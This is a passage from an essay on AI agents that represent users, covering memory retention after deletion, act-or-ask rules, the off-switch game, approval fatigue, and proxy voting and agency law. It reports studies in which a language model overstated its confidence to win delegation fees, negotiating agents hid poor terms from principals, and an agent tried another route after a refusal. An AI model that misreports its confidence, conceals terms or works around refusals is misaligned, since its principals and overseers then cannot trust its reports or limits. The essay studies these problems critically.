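Many chatbot users don't know that the chatbot stores memories they could look at. Several participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that a chatbot's memory lasted for only one conversation, and some users start a new chat to clear it. Deleting the old chat may not clear it either. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a study of the memories ChatGPT stored about more than 1,200 people, Garimella notes that an entry can remain after the conversation it came from is gone.

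### Deleted facts that come back

An assistant's memory page may not show everything it has stored about a user. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, such as health conditions and family events, and gave many of these unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they revealed the details to five assistants in ordinary conversation, deleted the chats but kept the saved memory, and then asked about each attribute. On average, these questions uncovered 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory pages displayed. ChatGPT's page showed 40% of them, while all the checks together found 81%. Claude's page showed everything that direct questions revealed, and Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the attributes.

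The researchers then deleted the saved memory as well, waited 48 hours in case the companies needed time to process the deletion, and asked again. The table gives the share of answers to direct questions that still revealed the correct detail.

| Assistant | Chats deleted, memory kept | Chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
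| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

The fifth assistant, the companion chatbot Replika, disclosed the right detail in 13.4% of its answers after full deletion. Deleting Copilot's memory appeared to have almost no effect in this test, but when Jarin and colleagues repeated it with conversations that included pasted text containing words such as "remember", Copilot's rate after deletion was only 1.9% and Gemini's was 7.9%. The ranking of the assistants is unreliable because the tests used only two invented people and the rates changed so much between tests. The more robust finding is that every assistant disclosed something after full deletion in at least one of the tests. A user who empties the memory page can't easily notice this without asking the assistant about the facts they wanted it to forget.

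A deleted fact may also survive in other entries that the system based on it, as with Ana's "prefers the cheapest contractor". In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) modified a small open model to track which stored data came from which exchange and exclude that data on request. The model revealed fewer deleted answers than when Ramesh only told it to forget. But a statistical test could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange, probably because later entries contained traces of it.

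Sometimes a system simply fails to apply a correction. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) studied a chatbot that coached people to exercise. One participant recovered from an ankle injury and told the chatbot to stop treating the injury as an obstacle, but the chatbot failed to update. That participant noticed and was annoyed, but many others didn't notice when the researchers switched them between more and less empathetic versions of the chatbot.

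### Satisfied or unaware?

There are two obvious ways to read Habermolt's eight revisers among 91 users. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, or they may not have noticed what was wrong with it. A little arithmetic shows why the figure can't settle the matter. Leaving aside people who changed their minds,

share who revise = e × n × a

where e is the share of users whose agent has said something they would object to, n is the share of those users who notice, and a is the share of those who notice and then correct it. If 10% of users have a grievance, 90% of them notice and all of those act, 9% of users revise something. If 90% have a grievance, 10% notice and all of those act, the result is also 9%. It is still about 9% if 90% have a grievance and 90% of them notice, but only one in nine of those can be bothered to act.

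People may leave memory entries and opinions unedited because they are satisfied with them. Most of the memory entries that Dash and colleagues examined were faithful to the conversation, and many people may consider an opinion good enough without agreeing with every word. The topics on Habermolt also seem not to have always been pressing, since one interview compared bananas and blueberries.

That explanation doesn't fit the evidence from other platforms as well. In a survey by the UK's communications regulator, reported in Ofcom's *Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective*, 22% of users hadn't known that such controls existed and 47% knew of them but had never used them. Of those who had tried them, 38% said their experience improved and 44% said it stayed the same. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes people who had tried to control their YouTube recommendations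 by trial and error and felt that nothing they did made a difference. According to DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective*, 39.3% of the people Mozilla surveyed felt this way. These people had noticed a problem and weren't satisfied, and some may well have stopped using the controls because they decided the controls didn't work.

Convenience also matters. Some of Mozilla's volunteers had a button that rejected a video with one click, whereas YouTube's own controls took at least two. Volunteers with the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos they watched, and those without it gave about 37. The difference was statistically significant only after Mozilla left out the heaviest users. Still, it suggests that many people had objections they weren't registering, since saving a click should have made little difference to people who were content.

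The evidence that people fail to notice errors is strongest where the errors are out of sight. In Liu and colleagues' survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. A chatbot user who thinks each conversation starts afresh won't look for a memory page. Habermolt's users were absent when their agents spoke, and had to open an email to find out what the agents had said. Even reading the email might not have been enough for them to notice an error, since Fell found that people can be very satisfied with an agent that often disagrees with them.

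Habermolt could find out which explanation is right by estimating e. It could ask a random sample of users to answer a question themselves, then show them what their agent had said. The sample would have to be random because the weekly email is designed to flag the actions most likely to be wrong. Users would have to answer first because seeing the agent's answer might influence theirs.

To estimate n, the platform could show consenting users draft opinions that contain deliberate mistakes, keep those drafts out of the deliberation, and count how many mistakes the users catch. A record of who opened the review page would distinguish users who read an opinion and left it unchanged from those who never saw it. To estimate a, the platform could give some users an easier way to make the correction, as Mozilla did.

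Mozilla's group with the button that did nothing could also be used to test whether users can tell if a control works. If people in that group were as likely as everyone else to say that their recommendations had improved, users can't tell, and surveys like Ofcom's provide little evidence about whether controls work.

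## When should the representative act, and when should it ask first?

Most of these controls, such as Habermolt's weekly email, let people respond only after an agent has acted. A representative can also ask first. If it checks with Ana before telling her neighbours that she opposes any rise in the charge, she can correct the claim before they read it. But if it checks every sentence with her, she might as well take part herself.

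### The price of a question

A simple rule compares the cost of a mistake with the cost of an interruption. Let p be the probability that the representative's choice is right, L the cost of an error and c the cost of asking. If Ana always answers correctly, asking costs her c, while acting alone costs her (1 − p) × L on average. The representative should therefore act alone only if

(1 − p) × L < c

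Suppose Ana rates the harm of a wrong vote at 10 and the harm of an interruption at 0.5, on any scale. The representative should then vote without asking only if p is above 0.95. If it is choosing between two wordings of a comment and she rates the harm of a poor choice at 1, it can choose without asking if p is above 0.5.

The rule depends on the representative knowing p. If it reports 0.97 but is right only 80% of the time, it calculates an expected loss of 0.3 and votes without asking. The real expected loss is 2 per decision, four times what Ana loses by answering a question. A representative that was also right 80% of the time but reported 0.80 would ask every time, and she would lose only 0.5 per decision. So good calibration, meaning that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, can matter more to Ana than a few extra points of accuracy.

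A question is also worth asking only if the answer could change what the representative does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, build this into a more general rule:

net value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now − c

To apply it, a language model estimates how likely each possible preference is, simulates the answers a user might give, and finds the best action after each. If Ana's representative doesn't know whether she prefers lime trees or cherry trees, but would vote for the courtyard either way, asking her before the vote has no value because her answer wouldn't change it. In tests that included choosing flights and shopping online, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. Those alternatives included fixed confidence thresholds, which need resetting whenever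 the stakes or the burden of asking change. But the method takes its probabilities from the model, so it doesn't solve the problem of the representative that reports 0.97.

Some systems can also refuse. *CATWAY* (2026) gives thresholds for a robot that can execute a command, ask about it or decline it. With one set of penalties, the robot should execute only if the chance that the command is clear is more than 18 times the chance that it is unsafe, with smaller allowances for other problems. For Ana's representative, refusing would mean abstaining, which makes sense if it can't reach her and a wrong vote would be worse than none.

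Whether an agent should ask also depends on what other agents need from the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each can search existing records for a missing detail, ask the person, or do other work. The paper shows that no ranking of the agents based on each one's situation alone is always optimal, because answering one delays the rest. An agent with other work to do may also do better by asking early, since it can work while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

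Searching soon becomes less useful. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Ana's records contain the answer, and a search finds it 80% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, the answer probably isn't there, and a second search has only a 13% chance. Her representative should probably reread the April interview once and then send its question early in the two weeks, rather than on the night before the vote.

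Early questions also stop mistakes from spreading. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents through tasks with many steps and repaired their mistakes. A model scheduled the checks to minimise total time, including time spent redoing work. Thirty-nine participants preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. In the cooperative, Ana's first written opinion shapes the draft budget and everything that follows, so it may be worth checking with her even if the representative is fairly sure of it.

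### Why uncertainty favours deferring

An agent can have a reason to defer even when it expects its plan to help. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only aim is to benefit a human, but which is unsure how much the human would value a certain action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human allow it or press the off switch. The paper is about when a capable AI system would let people turn it off, but a representative faces the same choice when it can propose a vote and wait for Ana's approval.

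Suppose the representative is considering a compromise budget. It estimates a 0.7 chance that accepting the compromise would gain Ana 10 and a 0.3 chance that it would lose her 20. If it does nothing, she gains 0. Its other options are worth:

- Accept at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Let Ana decide, if she never makes a mistake: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring adds 6 because Ana blocks the compromise whenever it would hurt her. This gain is (1 − p) × L in the act-or-ask rule, with p = 0.7 and L = 20.

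If Ana makes the wrong decision with probability e, she sometimes blocks a good compromise and sometimes allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 20 = 7 − 13e

If we ignore the burden of interrupting her, deferring is better than acting when e is below about 0.46. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 0.5, because her answer would not depend on whether the compromise was good for her.

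Overconfidence undermines this reason to defer. Suppose the representative puts the chance of a gain at 0.95 when it is really 0.7, and Ana errs 15% of the time. The representative calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and deferring about 7.9, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 1 and deferring about 5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

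advantage of deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × k

Here, s measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's real value, and k is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is more attractive when the robot is more uncertain, and less attractive when its expectation is firmer or the human is a worse judge. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving.

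Making an agent as unsure as possible doesn't solve this problem, because it then couldn't identify a plan worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's irrationality. The agent helps its user most when it is well calibrated, meaning that its uncertainty matches the evidence.

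### Obeying someone who makes mistakes

A representative that defers to Ana also acts on her mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses all of a person's orders to estimate what they want, then acts on the estimate. The paper proves that if the second robot's model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as the first, and better if the person makes mistakes. To gain this advantage, it must sometimes disobey. If Ana argues for the lift in five messages and then, typing in a hurry, tells her representative to vote for the roof, an obedient representative will vote for the roof.

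Milli and colleagues reply to this objection that the model probably isn't correct. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things a person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features still did better than one that simply obeyed. If Ana's profile covers cost, warmth and appearance but leaves out her concern for her elderly neighbour, her vote for the lift can look like a mistake even though it is what she wants. They therefore recommend erring towards obedience and towards including too many features in the model.

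They also propose a way to detect missing features. One standard method of estimating preferences picks the ones that make a person's orders most likely. A robot using this method should nearly always agree with the first order, because some set of preferences can explain almost any single order. If it often disagrees with first orders, its model is probably missing something and it should obey. With the first ten orders as a trial period, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm those of the others.

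The robots in this model could only obey or disobey. Ana's representative could also ask, "You've supported the lift until now. Did you mean the roof?" Asking this one question would keep it from either following a mistaken instruction or overruling a real change of mind.

### An advisor that people like and a delegate that earns more

People often prefer to approve an AI's decisions even when that may cost them money. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each game offered one kind of assistant. An Advisor proposed a move for the player to accept or change, a Coach commented on the player's own move, and a Delegate moved without approval. ("Delegate" here means an agent that acts alone, whether or not it does what its principal would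 do.) All three ran on the same model, and players could ignore them on any turn.

When asked which assistant they would use again, 44% of participants chose the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none. But groups did best with access to the Delegate. In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the greatest possible gain from trade. Groups with access to the Delegate exceeded this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the Coach and 0.6 for the Advisor. Only the Delegate's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after correcting for testing three assistants (p = 0.10).

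Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter", but their figures only partly support this explanation. When players asked the Advisor for an offer, they changed it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of players changed their offer after hearing from the Coach. However, accepted offers made with AI help were about as numerous and nearly as valuable with the Advisor as with the Delegate. The bigger difference was in the offers players made by hand, which created a joint gain of 3.11 in Delegate games and 2.68 in Advisor games. The Delegate may have improved the trades available to everyone, or better bargainers may have chosen to play by hand in those games. The assistant also took over ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice.

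More importantly for Ana, the researchers assigned the value of each chip, so the assistant already knew what its user wanted and had nothing to learn by asking. The experiment shows that requiring human approval can worsen the result when the goal is already clear and the AI is the better bargainer. Ana's representative has to guess whether she would accept a higher charge in exchange for a working lift, so some of the human input that seems harmful in the game could usefully correct its guesses.

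Zhu and colleagues suggest, among other designs, a compromise between the Advisor and the Delegate. The agent would queue its move with a short explanation and carry it out unless the user vetoed it within a set time. Silence would then count as approval, which would suit a minor comment better than a vote cast while Ana is on a plane. The design also saves little effort if she feels she has to keep checking the queue.

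### Agents that gain by sounding sure

An agent might also misstate its confidence because it gains from getting the job. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti study an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The user can also do the task herself, which always works but takes more effort. She should delegate only if the chance of success is above

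1 − (effort − fee) / value of the task

For a task worth 10 that would take 4 units of effort or a fee of 1, this threshold is 0.7. The agent knows its real chance of success and reports either high or low confidence.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of their two-round game, meaning that the agent would gain by departing from it. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure. An agent that bluffed would therefore earn a fee without damaging its reputation for honesty.

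They then put a language model in the agent's position and told the model its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In a second test, with real mathematics questions, the model had to estimate its own chances. When asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 0.822 and got 72.6% right, a gap of 0.096. In the game, the gap doubled to 0.192. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, as the average difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139.

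Given the reporting behaviour in the first test, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A more sceptical user could recover less than a third of that loss. Once an agent reports high confidence on most of its hard tasks, its reports no longer distinguish them from the easy ones, even if the user discounts every report.

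The study simulated users with formulas and gave the model explicit incentives that a personal representative may not have. But a developer that charges per action, or advertises an assistant that rarely interrupts, has some reason to prefer high confidence. Arghal and colleagues point out that training on users' approval could also encourage high confidence without anyone intending it.

The figures are discouraging for the act-or-ask rule even without those incentives. When the model reported a confidence of at least 0.90, it was right 86.8% of the time if asked directly and 74.0% in the game. With L at 10, acting on such reports would give an expected loss of about 1.3 or 2.6 per decision, well above the 0.5 lost by asking a question. Ana's representative should therefore base p on how often its past guesses matched her answers. It would be better still if someone other than the company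 that wants to sell her the service kept the record of those matches.

### Approving without looking

So far, Ana has read each question before answering it. But people who see many requests can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

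A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. Early in a session they blocked about 17%, but after 50 or more requests they blocked only about 5%. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for the automated check, and the testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Neither point easily explains why testers blocked fewer commands later in a session.

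This kind of error changes the off-switch calculation. Suppose Ana never blocks a good compromise but approves a share f of the bad ones. Deferring to her is then worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × f × 20 = 7 − 6f

If Ana catches 17% of bad compromises, f is 0.83 and deferring is worth about 2. If she catches 5%, it is worth 1.3. Subtracting 0.5 for the interruption leaves 0.8, less than the 1 she would get if the representative acted alone. The payoffs are invented and the error rates come from coding, but they illustrate how too many questions can make asking worse than not asking. An unnecessary question also makes Ana's answers to later, more important ones less reliable, and c should include that effect.

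One remedy is to let people settle common cases in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no background in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, a second left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

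The group with rules saw fewer requests than the group asked to approve every action, an average of 10.9 compared with 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach. Users in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Fewer interruptions therefore didn't produce better decisions here. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why.

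A representative shouldn't treat all these approvals as evidence of what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. If Ana approves ten comments in a row while boarding a train, her profile shouldn't record ten new preferences. Refusals can fail too. One practitioner turned down several requests, then watched the agent try another route and couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

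What the representative asks about may matter as much as how often it asks. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may need changing more often, but they also give people something they can judge. Ana would learn more from one message saying "I'll support the lift and the courtyard and accept up to €8 a month" than from a dozen requests to approve single sentences.

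### A political proxy that asks when unsure

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose a similar division of labour for politics. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, they imagine an AI that helps people decide how to vote and might eventually vote for them. It wouldn't need to ask when a voter's past behaviour made their position clear, but it would ask when it was unsure, and it might invite them to vote directly on the issues they cared about most. It could also guess a voter's position on a new question and check the guess with them. A mistake would be a reason for the system to ask more often and would help the voter judge how far to trust it. Each voter could decide how much error to accept.

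The guess-and-check step is the strongest part of the proposal because it measures p instead of relying on the AI's own estimate, but it would need many checks. A proxy that is right only 80% of the time would still get ten guesses in a row right about one time in nine. To be reasonably sure (at the usual 5% level) that a proxy's accuracy was at least 95%, a voter would need to see about 59 correct guesses in a row. Few people vote on 59 questions in a year. Hypothetical questions could supply the rest, but people may answer those differently. The developer could pool results from many voters, but a good average could hide poor results for people with unusual views.

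The rule "ask when unsure" also fails when the representative is confident but wrong. Hosseini and colleagues found that models rarely flagged the assumptions they used to fill gaps in someone's stated preferences. An outdated entry, such as Ana's April remark about the stairs, is just as dangerous because it gives her representative no reason to ask. The representative should therefore also ask about a few randomly chosen decisions it is confident about. It should record its guess first and show it to Ana only after she answers.

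Schneier and Sanders worry that frequent use of such a proxy could weaken people's political judgement, since people form many of their views by discussing and debating them. They also fear that voters may come to believe the AI's version of their preferences, as some of Fell's participants seemed to do. Voters' answers would then move toward the proxy's predictions, and its measured accuracy would rise even if it had never predicted their original preferences well.

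## What can people revoke, undo or correct by right?

Ana's representative will sometimes cast a vote or agree to a price that she would have refused, however well it chooses when to ask her. Her options then depend on the law as well as the software. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for human agents, paper forms and company databases. Shareholder voting is the closest parallel, since absent shareholders have long voted through other people.

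### Voting by proxy

A shareholder who can't attend a company's meeting can appoint a proxy to vote on their behalf. According to *Shareholder Voting*, a US government guide, most shareholders vote this way, often by authorising the company's managers. They mark their wishes on a card, which must have boxes for approval, disapproval and abstention under the rule that FindLaw reproduces. If a shareholder leaves the boxes blank, the card may let the proxy decide how to vote, as the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission explain in *Proxy Rules and Schedules 14A/14C*. The proxy can then act as a trustee, who uses their own judgement, rather than a delegate, who follows instructions. In the UK, Section 324A of the Companies Act 2006 requires a proxy to follow any instructions the shareholder gives.

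Shareholders can change their votes until quite late. The Federal Register's *Universal Proxy* (2021) says that under US state law, a later-dated proxy card invalidates an earlier one. Equiniti's *Proxy Voting*, a guide from a firm that keeps shareholder records, tells investors that their last vote before the meeting replaces all the others. Attending the meeting usually doesn't revoke a proxy by itself, and American companies commonly warn shareholders that they must also vote there.

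In the UK, under Section 330 of the Companies Act 2006, a proxy's vote stands unless the company receives notice before the meeting that the proxy's authority has ended. A company's articles can require that notice up to 48 hours ahead, not counting non-working days, so for a meeting at 10 a.m. on a Monday the deadline could be 10 a.m. on the previous Thursday. A shareholder who misses the deadline for revoking the proxy may still be able to override the proxy's vote by attending and voting in person. In *Cousins v International Brick* (1931), an English court held that a shareholder's own vote prevailed over that of a proxy whose authority had not been revoked in time.

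Authority can also expire. The Delaware Code's *Meetings of stockholders* limits a proxy to three years unless it provides for longer, and applies the same limit to proxies from members of organisations without shares. An AI representative's authority could expire much sooner. If Ana's authorisation from April had lapsed after three months, the representative would have needed a new one from her in July, after her knee operation.

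Delaware allows an irrevocable proxy only if the document states that it is irrevocable and the holder has a sufficient interest of their own, for example because they have bought the shares but the company has not yet registered the sale. Judge Laster linked these requirements to the "potentially mischievous effects" when a shareholder's and a proxyholder's interests diverge. A company that merely runs Ana's representative has no such stake in her cooperative, so this exception would not entitle it to keep her vote against her will.

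These statutes assume the proxy is a person, which an AI system is not. If Ana's representative sends in her vote, the cooperative might treat it as her own vote, delivered by software, or as a vote by the company that runs the software. The cooperative's rules should settle this in advance, because they may allow only another member to act as a proxy.

### Instructions that stay in force

In September 2025, SEC staff let the oil company Exxon Mobil offer small shareholders something closer to an AI representative. Shareholders who enrol give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends at every meeting. The staff allowed this in a no-action letter, in which they say they won't recommend enforcement against a plan the company has described. Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*, reports that the staff sent similar letters to Goldman Sachs and Tesla a year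 later, and that Tesla's letter covers any company that runs its programme the same way.

In Exxon's retail voting programme, overriding a standing instruction is separate from revoking it. According to Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025), once Exxon has filed its formal proxy statement, it may stop people from leaving the programme for that meeting, but it must still let them override the standing instruction with an ordinary proxy card. Participants get a yearly reminder that they are enrolled, according to JD Supra's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program*. Those whose standing instruction covers all matters get another reminder before contested board elections and certain major transactions.

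SEC rules normally limit a proxy to the next meeting. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Staff Permits Groundbreaking Retail Shareholder Voting Program* recounts Exxon's argument that the programme respects this limit because shareholders can override the instruction each time. The shareholder group As You Sow objected in *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote* (2025) that votes would go to management at all future meetings until people took steps to leave. The dispute depends on whether people will use an override. The low rates of correction on Habermolt and of feedback on YouTube give the critics some support, although shareholders who enrol have at least chosen their instruction, unlike Ana, who never chose "opposes any rise".

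Direct evidence is still scarce because companies made little use of these programmes in the 2026 season. Small investors vote only about 30% of their shares, while institutions vote roughly 77%, so enrolment could change results. Hunter quotes one activist who wanted people to be able to set standing instructions around their own priorities, such as climate protection. SEC staff answered in October 2026 that companies needn't offer alternatives but could, with caveats, let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations.

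### Votes held by a fund

People who own shares through a fund usually have no vote to delegate, because the fund manager casts it. Under the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, advisers with voting authority must understand a client's objectives reasonably well and vote in that client's best interest, which makes the manager a trustee. In December 2026, the same guidance addressed newer arrangements. Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*, reports that it accepts pass-through voting, in which investors decide how their share of the fund votes, and mirror voting, in which a fund copies the proportions of other shareholders' votes.

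The investment company Vanguard runs the largest pass-through programme for individuals. Through July 2025, it had more than 82,000 participants, who directed nearly $9 billion of the $264 billion in eligible assets, or about 3.4% (Vanguard, 2025). By September 2026, it had more than half a million participants and covered funds worth about $4 trillion (Vanguard, 2026). The number of participants grew sixfold and eligible assets grew about fifteenfold, so much of the growth in participation may have come from opening the programme to more people.

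In 2025, 65% of participants in Vanguard's voting programme picked a policy other than the company's own. People who take the trouble to choose may differ from other investors, but the figure suggests that a manager's judgement is a poor guide to what many participants want. Their control is coarse, because one policy decides thousands of separate votes, and Vanguard automatically applies their choice to funds that join the programme later. Someone who likes a policy except for its position on executive pay cannot correct that position alone.

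### AI that votes shares

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose to solve this with a model of each investor. A language model would read investor i's stated preferences and estimate the probability P(i) that they would support a proposal. The fund would weight the estimates by each investor's share of its assets, v(i):

estimated support = sum over all investors of v(i) × P(i)

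Suppose three investors hold 55%, 25% and 20% of a fund, and the model estimates their probabilities of supporting a proposal as 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Estimated support is 0.33 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.45, so a fund that votes all its shares with the majority opposes the proposal. But Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no first. Only the largest investor then counts as a supporter, so support is 0.55 and the fund votes in favour. An investor with an accurate profile could therefore lose because of the rounding rule, and correcting the profile would not reveal this.

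Under the proposal, the representative would notify investors of each decision and the reasons for it, and investors could add context, fix misinterpretations or update their views. The representative should send the notice while the investor can still override the decision, because a notice that arrives after the meeting would help only with later votes. The proposal also aims for models to predict how people would vote with more time and knowledge, and for investors to be able to check those predictions. This would move the representative from delegate towards trustee and make errors harder to prove, since "I wouldn't have voted that way" would no longer settle the matter. The proposal has not yet been tested on investors.

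JPMorgan's asset management arm already uses AI for voting, but on its own behalf as manager. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the arm had dropped ISS and Glass Lewis, the two dominant firms that advise investors on votes, and would rely on an internal system called Proxy IQ. Banking Dive reports that the change applies to US votes and was due for completion in the first quarter. According to a memo quoted in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors*, the AI analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. Those descriptions mention no model of each client's preferences, so a client who dislikes a vote would have to dispute the firm's policy.

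Another system shows what a useful record of an AI's votes might contain. Koster, Kaltenböck and Bos's *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, written by the founders of Proxywise AI and an adviser, describes software that turns an institution's written voting policy into separate rules. For each ballot item, the software records which rules applied, which vote each one supported, and the passages it relied on from company filings. It sends unclear cases to a person. When users override a recommendation, it stores their reason and can save the decision as a precedent for similar cases.

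In two trials alongside institutions' existing procedures, recommendations could favour shareholders' proposals more often than the institution had in the past, often because the written policy was too general. The developers recommend adding examples and checking the rules against old votes. They are describing their own product and report no error rates, but the record would help Ana because it could show that only "opposes any rise" counted against the lift. Storing the reason also matters, because a precedent saved without one might turn a single exception into a lasting mistake.

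A record of rules doesn't show how firmly each rule determined the vote. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall found that small changes to the wording of an AI's instructions noticeably changed how often its votes matched ISS's. The record should therefore include how the AI would have voted with each rule removed or reworded. A similar preview would help Ana when she edits her profile.

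### Delegating a vote and taking it back

Liquid democracy builds the ability to override a delegate into the voting system. *Liquid Democracy* (Hall, 2025) explains that each person can vote directly or delegate their vote to someone they trust. In many versions, delegates can pass votes on. Suppose Ana delegates to Ben, and Ben delegates to Carla. Carla now holds three votes, including her own. If Ana then votes herself, Carla's total drops to two, and Ana's delegation can remain in place for the next question. If Ana instead withdraws the delegation and doesn't vote, Carla's total still drops to two, but nobody casts Ana's vote.

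This works only if Ana can learn before voting closes how Carla will vote, and if the system still accepts the change. Many organisations that vote with blockchain tokens count delegations as they stood when voting opened, so a member who moves their tokens after that in response to a delegate's announcement affects only later votes.

Hall points to low participation and to votes being concentrated among a few delegates. Good figures on how often people overrule or drop their delegates are hard to find, and a low rate would be as hard to interpret as Habermolt's. Concentration might also weaken the threat of withdrawal, since a delegate who votes on behalf of thousands of people loses little when Ana leaves.

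### Why Ana may have to honour a deal she never approved

Deals are harder to take back than votes because somebody else has relied on them. Agency law governs agents, who act for other people, called principals. It starts with actual authority, the power a principal gave the agent. If Ana tells a human agent to sell her sofa for at least €300, the agent has no actual authority to accept €220.

The buyer may be able to enforce the lower price anyway. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, an agent has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct lead the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may make the deal. If Ana's advertisement tells buyers to "agree a price with my agent", a buyer cannot know about the €300 limit. Ana bears the loss because she chose the agent and created the impression that it could agree the price. The law would not protect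 a buyer who had seen the limit, or one who relied only on the agent's own claim to have authority.

Apparent authority can also outlast revocation. If Ana dismisses her agent on Monday and tells nobody else, a buyer already negotiating with the agent may still reasonably rely on a deal struck on Tuesday. Revoking an AI representative's authority should therefore include notifying everyone it is dealing with, which software could do at once.

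If the agent had neither kind of authority, Ana can still adopt the deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She can ratify expressly, or by behaviour such as keeping the money once she knows the terms. She generally can't keep the parts she likes and reject the rest, and a ratification doesn't bind her if she didn't know the important facts. An AI representative that hides a poor term from its principal, as some of Pan and colleagues' negotiating agents did, could leave both sides unsure whether the deal is binding.

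If a human agent ignored Ana's limit, she could often recover her loss from that agent. Software owns nothing, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Ana would have to claim against the supplier, whose terms may limit its liability. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view of software in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It made the airline compensate a customer for its chatbot's false information about refunds, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

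### Errors in automated transactions

Electronic commerce laws generally recognize contracts that nobody read. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew of it. The Act also lets someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's program undo the result if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return whatever they received, and not have benefited from it.

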